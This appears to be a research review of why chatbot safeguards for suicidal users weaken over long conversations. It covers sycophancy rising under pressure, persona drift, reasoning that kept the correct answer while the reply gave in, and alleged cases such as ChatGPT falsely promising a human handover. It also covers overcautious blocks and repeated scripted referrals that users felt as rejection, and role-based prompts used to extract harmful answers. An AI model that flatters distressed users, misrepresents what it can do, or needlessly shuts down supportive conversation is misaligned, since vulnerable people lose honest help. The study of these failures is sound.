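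Not every chatbot drifts towards compliance. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model, and counted how often its replies invited a suicidal user to keep talking. Only 14% did, and an invitation was 16% as likely after seven turns as on the first turn. A test that looked only for dangerous help would score these replies as safe, though the user might well feel abandoned.

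### How far to trust simulated tests

In SIM-VAIL and in Cheng and colleagues' tests, the simulated users were designed to make the chatbot fail, so the failure rates are far higher than ordinary users would see. The simulations look fairly convincing one exchange at a time. When 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges from SIM-VAIL, they judged 44% to read as genuine, another 36% to be broadly plausible, and only 1% to be clearly artificial. No teenagers checked whether SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers sounded realistic.

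A more serious problem is that a simulated user can't become more hopeless because of a cold reply, lose sleep, or come back the next night more attached. If the harm in these cases came from a person and a chatbot making each other worse, a simulation leaves out the chatbot's effect on the person. Moore and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using real people's words, but the people in their transcripts were responding to the original chatbot and can't respond to the new one. Their results point the same way as the simulations, which makes it less likely that the simulated users created the whole pattern.

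Automated graders make many mistakes, though people disagree with each other about as often. In SIM-VAIL, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with an individual clinician's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two clinicians rating the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41. The grader that Moore and colleagues used matched human judgments about 78% of the time. In SAFE-Teen, the grader agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 cases where one did apply, agreement was only fair, at 0.66 on a scale that corrects for chance.

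Random grading mistakes would only blur the difference between early and late turns. But a grader that reads the entire conversation could create a false difference if a growing sense of crisis led it to mark the same reply more harshly at turn 10 than at turn 2. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this risk in their study.

Claude models played the users and graded the replies in SIM-VAIL, which may have favored the Claude model that came out safest. When the researchers retested that model with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, its average score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9, still better than the next best chatbot's 3.02. Microsoft, which sells the Copilot chatbot, employs one of the lead researchers and paid for the clinicians' ratings. Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested.

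Most of the tests reach the models through an API, which lets programs send text to a model directly. That leaves out the system instructions, classifiers and memory that a product adds, so developers can fairly object that the results aren't what a user would see. Kirgis and colleagues checked this by running the same 14 scenarios through the ChatGPT website and through the API versions that OpenAI describes as equivalent. Two research assistants graded each of the 1,120 replies.

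The API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the website version, which referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website did slightly worse. Testing through the API can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is, and nobody can know which without testing both. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A result for a named model may no longer hold within weeks, even if the name stays the same.

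SAFE-Teen also tested chatbots with added instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, similar to what real products give their models. The instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Both figures are high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of a scenario's copies. Without the instructions, the failure rate was 19.9% in the copies where the teenager accepted an offer of help.

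Researchers have done least to answer the objection that their tests are too short. Ten or twenty turns is an evening's chat. Adam Raine sent over 300 messages in a single day, according to his parents, and Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten months. Even the 370 messages in the longest of Moore and colleagues' tests might cover only a day or two of the heaviest use. Each test also covers a single conversation, so it misses whatever a product's memory carries from one week to the next. Salmani and Lewis's curve flattens, which might mean that the worst of the decline is over by the fiftieth reply, but it comes from models talking to copies of themselves about an unrelated subject.

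Longer tests are possible, but they are expensive and hard to share. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages because they could not reliably remove names and other identifying details from longer stretches. They have not released the extended transcripts, so other researchers can't repeat the test that comes closest to the question in the lawsuits.

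## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

Scoring every turn shows when a chatbot's replies get worse, but not what changed inside the system. Researchers have proposed several causes that can operate together. A long night of messages from a distressed teenager could trigger most of them. The evidence is uneven because some comes from therapy-like conversations and some from chatbots arguing about how traffic lights detect cars.

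### Old instructions in a growing text

Each time a language model generates a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token in its context window, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. In this step, called attention, the model computes a score for each earlier token, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

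Suppose one token carries an instruction to take any mention of suicide seriously. It scores 2, and every other token scores 0. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, the instruction's weight is 7.4 / (7.4 + n), where n is the number of other tokens. The instruction's score stays at 2, but its weight falls as more tokens share the same total, from 60% with 5 other tokens to 13% with 50 and 1.5% with 500.

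Training can offset this. If the model had learned to give the instruction a score of 6, the instruction would still get 45% of the weight among 500 other tokens. Real models also run many attention computations in parallel, so a small average share doesn't prove that an instruction has stopped working.

The best-known test of this idea is *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system instruction, such as always replying in French. At each of eight rounds, they swapped the latest message for a test question and used a program to check whether the chatbot still followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, a Llama 2 model from Meta gradually stopped following its instruction as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other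 chatbot's instruction, which it could only pick up from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues then measured attention in a smaller Llama 2 model. In the part of the model they plotted, the share of attention going to the instruction stayed nearly flat while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution would instead produce a smooth decline with every added token, whoever wrote it. They explain the pattern with an idealised model in which the chatbot's text stays close to the instruction in the language model's internal space, while the user's text pulls away from it. If that is right, what the user adds matters more than the total length.

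To test whether falling attention to the instruction causes the drift, Li and colleagues artificially increased the instruction's share of attention. The chatbot then followed its instruction better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the instruction before the user's messages worked even better late in a conversation. Both results support the theory, though Li and colleagues still present it as a hypothesis. They tested instructions about language, format, character and memorised facts, so the results provide no direct evidence about distressed users.

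Later work suggests that fading instructions can't fully explain why safeguards weaken. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with chatbots whose system instructions contained no guidance on disagreement. In *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the chatbots had no system instructions. In both studies the chatbots' behaviour shifted during the conversation, although they had no relevant instructions that could fade.

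Safety training isn't part of the text, so it can't lose weight as the conversation grows, but a trained habit still needs something in the text to trigger it. If a user wrote at turn 3 that they wanted to die and asks an ordinary-looking question at turn 200, a careful reply depends on how much weight turn 3 still gets, which is none if the program has dropped it to make room. This could explain why protective replies became rarer when Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of the same user message, though there could be other causes.

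### Training and testing on short conversations

Safety training makes good replies more likely in situations that resemble the training examples. If most examples consist of one message and one reply, the model learns to answer a first mention of suicide well, but its behaviour after 150 turns depends on how well that training generalises to long conversations.

Li and colleagues attribute the drift they measured to developers training models to continue text and give single good replies, then releasing them for open-ended conversation. Cheng and colleagues see a similar gap in safety testing for mental health, which they say mostly uses single or short exchanges. They think developers have become good at catching openly dangerous phrases, and that the larger remaining danger comes from a chatbot's attempts to comfort someone over many turns.

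A short test can miss a weakness. In a test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, endorsed none of the 100 stereotypes within five turns but had endorsed 20 by turn 25.

Some evidence suggests that training coverage matters too. All four commercial models in that test gave way less often on stereotypes than on false facts. Tang and colleagues think this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to stick to a correct fact when someone keeps disputing it. The questions themselves could also explain the difference, since it may be easier to invent a plausible new argument about traffic lights than about an ethnic group.

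A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on short conversations and one on long ones, and compare them at turn 100. Only developers could run this test on commercial models, and they say little about the length of their training conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than Opus 4.1 at continuing difficult emotional conversations, which suggests that better training can remove much of the weakness. But Anthropic changed many things between those two models, so the comparison can't show whether longer training conversations caused the improvement.

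### The model's own earlier replies

Most texts are consistent, so a model trained to continue text tends to keep the manner of its earlier replies. Each softened answer makes another soft answer a more natural continuation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe after a safe reply and an 80% chance after an unsafe one. The share of unsafe replies would rise from 1% at the first turn to about 4% at the tenth, then level off just below 5%. Failures would cluster, as they did in the data on self-treatment, and the curve would flatten, as Salmani and Lewis's did. But as long as every earlier reply had been safe, the chance of an unsafe one would stay at 1%. Under these assumptions, the chatbot's own replies can prolong a failure but can't start one. They could start one only if replies that were slightly lax but still counted as safe made later replies less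 safe.

Some evidence from emotional conversations suggests that a chatbot's later replies are influenced by the earlier ones. In SIM-VAIL, replacing a reply with a safer one had a small lasting effect. Anthropic's models did worse when they continued conversations containing older models' poor replies, though Anthropic didn't test the same conversations without those replies.

A soft reply raises the risk of further soft replies, but other results show that a chatbot can still recover. Tang and colleagues scored how firmly a chatbot held its position at each turn, from 4 (fully) to 0 (collapse, meaning it stated the false claim as true). A falling score did not reliably predict a collapse. Chatbots sometimes dropped the correct answer from one reply and restored it in a later one, and those that resisted pressure better were also more likely to recover.

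### Rewards for agreement

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies and choose the better one, a second model learns from these choices to score replies, and training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with users. In a standard scoring method, the chance that raters prefer one reply to another is 1 / (1 + e^(-d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, d is about 0.4. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(βd), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

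Suppose a model goes along with a user's false belief 30% of the time before this training, and that all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies another. The rate rises to 39% with β at 1 and 76% with β at 5, so a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The starting rate also matters, since a model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7% with β at 5. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps favouring agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

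Conversation length matters because a user's belief becomes clearer as they repeat it. Someone who says once that nobody would miss them has hinted at a belief, but by the twentieth time it has become a premise of the conversation, and agreeing with the user means accepting it. Pushback from the user also shows the model which reply they want.

The multi-turn measurements broadly support this account, with exceptions. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models over five turns and concluded that alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, amplifies sycophancy. In debates, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its position after one objection 94% of the time before tuning and 45% after it. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama barely changed, and the largest Qwen model, from Alibaba, improved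 from 89% to 100%. On questions with a false premise, tuning usually helped. The damage is clearest in small models and may not be as large in the models behind ChatGPT.

GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, held its position well in those debates, averaging 4.67 on a scale where 5 means it never gave way. On questions built around stereotypes, it averaged only 1.23. Because its resistance varied so much by subject, neither score is much help in predicting how it would respond to a suicidal user.

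Tang and colleagues extended the test to 25 turns, with a simulated user who adapted to each reply. These are the percentages of conversations in which the commercial models had collapsed:

| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
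| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These numbers are running totals, which can only go up, so an increase doesn't by itself show that safeguards weakened. Claude Sonnet 5 had collapsed on 42 of the 100 false facts by turn 5. Of the remaining 58 conversations, 20 collapsed in the next five turns, or about a third. Of the 30 that had not collapsed after turn 15, only 2 did in the next five. The risk per turn fell, so most of the increase in the total came from exposure to more turns. The conversations most prone to collapse probably collapsed first, which could hide a rising risk within each conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and it may have graded its own responses leniently.

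The chatbot's position weakened in 44% of the turns in which the simulated user made an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% for logical arguments, appeals to credibility and plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the chatbot's position was already weakening. This result is still the most relevant to crisis conversations, because distressed people often make emotional appeals without meaning them as a tactic.

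Tang and colleagues also read the saved reasoning of the four models that produce it. In half or more of the collapses they analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one example, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. This resembles the saved reasoning in SAFE-Teen that identified a risk and then dropped a protective step. In both cases the model had the relevant information but its reply gave in anyway, so giving such a model more facts about suicide risk probably wouldn't help much.

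In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used more natural, five-turn conversations about subjects such as work, health and family. With ordinary instructions, eight current models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of these conversations. The failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology. In 94% of the sycophantic conversations, the failure that the grader cited came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly across the five replies.

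Repeated pressure doesn't always make models more sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text, and two were less sycophantic in their reasoning under multi-turn pressure than under a single push. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's rate was 37% under a single push and 11% under multi-turn pressure.

Instructions also affect sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, the share of its conversations that were sycophantic fell from 27% to 3%. In a separate set of scenarios, the share of replies that ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared rose from under 1% to about 16%.

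### Persona drift

A model trained on a vast amount of writing can imitate many kinds of speaker, and developers train it to play one, a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for that character inside three freely available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues told each of three models to play 275 roles, among them jester, ghost and consultant, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. As it answered, they recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Averaging these gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The main difference between the roles was the same in all three models, with consultants and evaluators at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the consultants. The researchers then subtracted the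 average position of the role-played characters from the average position of the assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' activations along it. Shifting them away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and life history, and large shifts made some write mystical prose. Shifting them towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that used a harmful role to get harmful answers.

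In the next experiment, Lu and colleagues had three AI models play users in ordinary conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations in each setting and tracked the chatbot's position turn by turn. It stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three chatbot models and all three simulated users. The simulated users were not trying to break the chatbot. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved it furthest.

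Drift isn't necessarily harmful, since a model can leave the assistant character and become a kindly poet. In a separate test, the further a model had moved from the assistant character after one message, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

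In two examples, a chatbot moved away from its assistant persona as an emotional conversation went on, and it gave harmful replies. Qwen promised a simulated user who was cutting off other people that it would always be there, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user who was growing attached to it, but it later claimed a special bond and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

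Lu and colleagues then tried to limit the drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, based on the model's usual range, and raising the activations to that minimum whenever they fell below it. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers, this cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Before the change, at least 65% of replies were harmful, so more than a quarter still were afterwards.

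When Lu and colleagues replayed the two emotional conversations with this limit, Qwen suggested connecting with other people and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. This is encouraging, but they tested only two conversations and kept the user messages the same. The 60% figure comes from deliberate attempts to extract harmful content, so it doesn't measure how much the limit would help a suicidal user.

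The chatbot's position on the axis mostly followed what the user had just written, which complicates the idea that drift is gradual. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one example, Qwen had been playing a criminal and returned to its assistant range after a series of practical questions. It then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns. A conversation with someone in despair drifts partly because the person keeps sending despairing messages, and a change of subject may undo some of the drift.

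### Filters that read one message, and memory

A classifier that scores each message alone isn't affected by anything said earlier, so none of the causes above can weaken it, but it also can't add up evidence across messages. Suppose one user in a thousand is in crisis, and that such users are twice as likely as others to send a certain kind of bleak remark. After one such remark, the chance that the user is in crisis is still only about 0.2%. After ten, it would be about 50% if each remark were independent evidence. The classifier would score each of the ten messages at 0.2% and flag none of them. Real remarks overlap as evidence, so the true chance after ten would be lower than 50%, but still above 0.2%.

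Clinical accounts of suicide suggest that signs of risk are often spread out like this. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory that the desire for suicide can come from two feelings together, being a burden to others and not belonging anywhere. A teenager might express one on Monday and the other on Thursday. They also report that risk can rise and fall within a single conversation, and that past behaviour, above all a previous attempt, is the best predictor of future risk. Most chatbots have no access to that history unless the user has told them.

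Memory features could help with this, but they might also make it worse. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a typical memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, finds the notes that seem relevant to a new conversation, and inserts them into the context window. The model receives the notes without the exchanges they came from. A note that someone prefers a close, informal tone would carry the intimacy into the next chat. A warning sign would carry over only if the system recorded it and later selected it as relevant.

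For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and gave models different kinds of context drawn from it. Profiles built from a user's history increased sycophancy, or excessive agreement, the most, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was artificial, which suggests that extra text alone can have an effect. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models checked, though they still failed about 30% of the time.

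The loss of warning signs is plausible, but it is inferred from how these systems work rather than from measurements. The Raine case points to a different failure. According to the family, ChatGPT's memory stored warning signs, but the safeguards made too little use of them.

### Gradual decline, sudden failure and the recorded cases

| Cause | What it predicts | Recorded case it fits best |
|---|---|---|
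| Fading instructions | Slow decline within a chat, with a sudden drop if a disclosure leaves the context window | None clearly |
| Short training examples | Good early replies, then worse ones as the chat outgrows the training | The long Common Sense Media conversations |
| The model's own replies | Failures that cluster after the first one | Adam Raine's last weeks, if the replies were in the same chats |
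| Rewards for agreement | A sudden change straight after pushback | Adam's exchange of 21 March 2025 |
| Persona drift | Slow change as the user's messages become more personal | Possibly Mathias Habib's conversations |
| Classifiers that read one message | The same blind spot from the first turn to the last | Sewell Setzer's last exchange |

A single conversation is a poor guide to whether safeguards weakened gradually or failed suddenly. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply rises steadily from zero to 20% over 100 turns. Half of all conversations would contain an unsafe reply by turn 26, although the chance at that turn would be only about 5%. Someone reading a conversation that first went wrong at turn 26 would see 25 safe replies and then an unsafe one, and might reasonably call the failure sudden.

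The exchange of 21 March is easier to interpret because ChatGPT answered only one turn after refusing. One turn barely changes how much weight the model gives old instructions, and it leaves a persona little time to drift. But Adam had now supplied a harmless reason, and a model in the habit of agreeing would accept a user's account of himself. ChatGPT may also have been influenced by its own earlier messages, which had allegedly suggested such a reason.

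Length doesn't explain ChatGPT's poor reply to Adam's first disclosure, or Hero's unchanging optimism with Juliana Peralta. Mathias Habib's case fits persona drift only loosely, because the philosophical conversations Lu and colleagues tested were about AI itself, while he was asking about Stoicism.

Fading instructions, the pull of earlier replies and persona drift all start again with each new chat. They can explain why a chatbot gets worse over several hours of one chat, but not a decline over months like the one the Raines allege. The logs could help tell the two apart. If the unsafe replies came mostly late in individual chats, these three causes would be the more likely explanation. If they came in the later months, regardless of their place in a chat, the more likely causes would be the chatbot's memory of earlier chats, a change to the model or a change in Adam himself.

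## When a crisis referral feels like rejection

A chatbot can follow its safeguards throughout a long conversation and still fail the user by answering every mention of dying with the same helpline message, until the user takes the message as a sign that the conversation is over.

A chatbot may send a scripted referral because the user's message contains a phrase on a list, because a classifier scores the message above a threshold, or because the model learned in training to answer such messages with a helpline number. The chatbot typically uses standard wording to express concern, state what it can't do, and name a helpline or advise seeing a professional. It sends the same text again when a later message triggers a referral.

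A classifier that scores each message separately doesn't account for the referrals it has already triggered. If someone sends 60 messages in a night and the classifier flags one in five, they see the same crisis referral 12 times. The first may tell them something they didn't know. By the twelfth, they have probably decided not to call and may have explained why, but the referral stays the same. It can then feel as if the chatbot is backing away, as it would if a friend kept giving the same answer.

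Suicidal messages are so rare that most of the messages a classifier flags can be false alarms. Many people who see a referral are therefore probably not in crisis, and the referral doesn't fit their situation.

### What users say about referrals

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60, in eight countries, who used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Inflection's Pi. Most said the chatbots had helped them, but a majority also said that safety messages had disrupted the support. Li, 18, compared being turned away to losing the last chance to talk to someone. A.D., 25, couldn't see why one of his messages had set off a warning. He began avoiding certain subjects, because a misplaced warning "almost hurts more than it helps".

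Anna, 24, told a chatbot that she was depressed, and it reasonably advised her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called her local crisis line and it hadn't helped. The chatbot ignored this, the most important thing she had told it, and repeated its advice. She described going round in a circle with it.

For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people from several continents. Dayo, a 32-year-old woman in Nigeria, said that when she typed anything about suicide, ChatGPT returned an error instead of a reply, even after she refreshed the page. She felt alone and unsupported. By her account, the block came without a helpline number, which made it harsher than a scripted referral. Other participants had found ways around the safety controls so they could talk more fully about their mental health. Song and colleagues warn that blocking the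 subject could reinforce the stigma that already keeps people from mentioning it.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, defined broadly to include redirections and referrals. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. When one user mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what the system might do with the information. A disabled user said that suggestions to take a walk outside could make her distress worse. She also avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a police visit and because it had once checked her location.

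Gentler wording did not necessarily help. Some refusals were blunt notices, while others were cautious phrases mixed into an otherwise normal reply. The disabled user preferred the blunt notices because she could at least tell what had happened. She said the other kind "pollutes the voice" that was supposed to support her.

Another user said that being refused felt like losing a friend, and he was angry. He later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He also said that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

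The survey results are milder than the interviews. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Tang, Qian and colleagues took the examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so these averages are better than one might expect. Participants rated the long-term effects higher than the short-term effects, at 4.07 against 3.49, which fits the account of the man who was angry at first and grateful later. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, so many of them were rating other people's experiences.

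In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, and users complained publicly. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (2025), some accused the company of treating adults like children, while others welcomed the change. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the switch applied to single messages and was temporary. The voice in a long chat could therefore change for one reply and then change back. The complaints show that some users noticed and disliked this, but those helped by a rerouted reply had little reason to post about it.

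Even a large set of online posts can be a poor source on referrals. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities about AI risks and chatbot addiction. They collected 2,428 posts, but the counts in their table of themes add up to 1,185. None of their 14 themes concerns referrals or refusals. The largest, with 176 posts, covers addiction, dependency and the displacement of human relationships. Some users who had grown attached to a companion chatbot felt "pushed away" after an update changed its behaviour, which suggests attachment makes a sudden change in its manner hurt more.

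The three interview studies together include 46 users, all of whom had chosen to use chatbots and agreed to talk about it. Few described being suicidal when they got a referral, and nobody compared them with similar people who got none. The interviews are good evidence that some users feel rejected and of their reasons, but they can't show how common the feeling is or whether it makes suicide more likely. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that the psychological harm may raise the risk of physical harm. Its user quotes match those in Siddals and colleagues' interviews, so it offers a hypothesis rather than new evidence.

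### Tests of referral quality

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether chatbots answer or deflect the right questions. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide from very low to very high risk. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 replies.

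ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk and never directly answered those with very high risk. Between these extremes, the level of risk made little difference to whether they answered, and both often answered questions that the clinicians had rated high-risk, when they should have referred the user to help. Gemini was much less likely to give direct answers, and it deflected even some factual questions that it could have answered with little danger. All the questions were single messages, so the results don't show what happens after a user turns down a referral.

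In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbot apps with messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None met the researchers' standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 were inadequate. A common fault was failing to give emergency contact details, which is one of the simplest things a safeguard can do. For some apps, then, failing to refer users to help is a more urgent problem than making a referral that feels like rejection.

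Both tests score what the chatbot wrote. An app could do well on them with a message that users have learned to skip.

### Whether people call

No published study appears to have followed people after a chatbot referred them to a helpline and compared their helpline use with that of similar people who got no referral. The closest is *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, for which Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, asking about the most memorable occasion. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call, eventually went to sleep.

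The result is striking, but it is weak evidence about people in immediate danger, because only four respondents said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Even if half of all such people called a helpline after a referral, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody in a group of four did. Ajmani and colleagues also don't report how many of the 53 received a referral. They recruited through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot. People who left the chat to call a helpline might not think of the experience as being about a chatbot, so they may have been less likely to respond.

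After the conversation, 20% of respondents sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The survey can't show whether the chatbot caused this, but it suggests that counting only helpline calls would miss much of the help people find.

Ajmani and colleagues also cite research suggesting that helpline notices on search engines do little to increase calls. A randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) suggests that how a platform makes the referral matters. People in crisis on an online peer-support service received information about crisis services. Some also had a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using those services and responded to the obstacle they named. A few hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in that group. The outcome was self-reported, but the comparison is much stronger than anything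 available for today's chatbots.

### A human who did not come

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that November, in the same group of seven suits as Amaurie Lacey's family. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him during an hours-long conversation on the night he died. According to CNN, which reviewed the chats, ChatGPT first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours.

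According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT also told him that it was letting a human take over, someone trained to support people in such moments. When he asked whether it could really do that, the chatbot replied that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

The chatbot's explanation is not reliable evidence of where the message came from, because a language model has no dependable access to the software around it. OpenAI may have written the promise as fixed text, or the model may have generated it, since handovers to a human are common in the customer service chats that models learn from. The company's records should show which happened. Either way, OpenAI had no system at the time for connecting a suicidal user to a person.

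If the allegation is accurate, the promise that someone was coming was worse than an ordinary scripted referral, because it gave the user a reason to wait instead of calling a helpline. Once he learned that the promise was false, he also had reason to distrust any later safety message.

### From refusing to staying in the conversation

The Raines' lawyers trace ChatGPT's failures to changes in the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. OpenAI first gave such rules to the people who rated training examples, and since May 2024 it has published them in a document called the *Model Spec*. The main instructions on self-harm have been:

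| Date | What OpenAI told its models to do |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including material that promotes or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations, acknowledge the user's feelings, offer reassurance and keep talking, without encouraging self-harm |
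| October 2025 | Apply similar care to signs of delusions and mania, and avoid isolating users from other people |

*News Alert*, the summary from the plaintiffs' side, describes the second and third rows as two deliberate removals of protection meant to keep users engaged. The first came five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the second two months before Adam Raine died. The lawyers object that the 2025 rules told ChatGPT to try to prevent "imminent" harm, a word they say excluded months of talk about suicide. They also point out that OpenAI's list of fully disallowed content still covered areas such as intellectual property but no longer included suicide prevention.

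OpenAI did change ChatGPT's rules on self-harm, but the plaintiffs overstate the change. They say the 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, but those rules covered requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which doesn't clearly include a teenager saying he feels hopeless. *News Alert* quotes the May 2024 instruction not to quit the conversation but leaves out the instructions to encourage support and provide crisis resources, which *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* includes. The February 2025 document also kept a section headed "Do not encourage self-harm".

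ChatGPT's reply to Adam's first disclosure, in December 2024, counts against the theory that the rules caused the failure. As the lawyers quote it, the reply did not encourage him to seek help, though the rules then in force required it. The replies his parents describe from April 2025 would also have broken the rules of that time. The model was not following OpenAI's published rules, so stricter rules might not have changed what it wrote.

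A better argument for the plaintiffs is that a rule to refuse is easier to train and check than a rule to be supportive without enabling harm. Anyone can tell whether a chatbot refused, but even clinicians often disagree about whether a reply struck that balance, and a model can learn a vague rule badly. The rules also gave the chatbot little guidance on what to do when someone had turned down help several times and kept talking. When Futurism asked OpenAI why it had made the changes and whether it had consulted mental health experts, a spokesperson replied with condolences and a list of current safeguards.

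There was a good reason to move away from refusal. The 2024 rules noted that talking about suicidal thoughts may be a cry for help, and Dayo's experience shows what a flat refusal is like for the person asking. A clinician whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed said that people often think about suicide and getting help at the same time. Ending the conversation may shut out the part of them that wants help. OpenAI's internal documents might show whether it acted for that reason, to increase use of its product, or both.

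### How one failure can produce the other

Users who feel rejected have a reason to hide what they mean, which makes them harder to protect. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of messages from people who speak plainly about suicide and 30% from those who disguise it, and each scripted referral leads a fifth of those still speaking plainly to start disguising their messages. After five referrals, about two-thirds would be disguising them, and the overall catch rate would have fallen from 90% to about 50%, even though the classifier had not changed. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but A.D. described censoring himself after a single warning he didn't understand.

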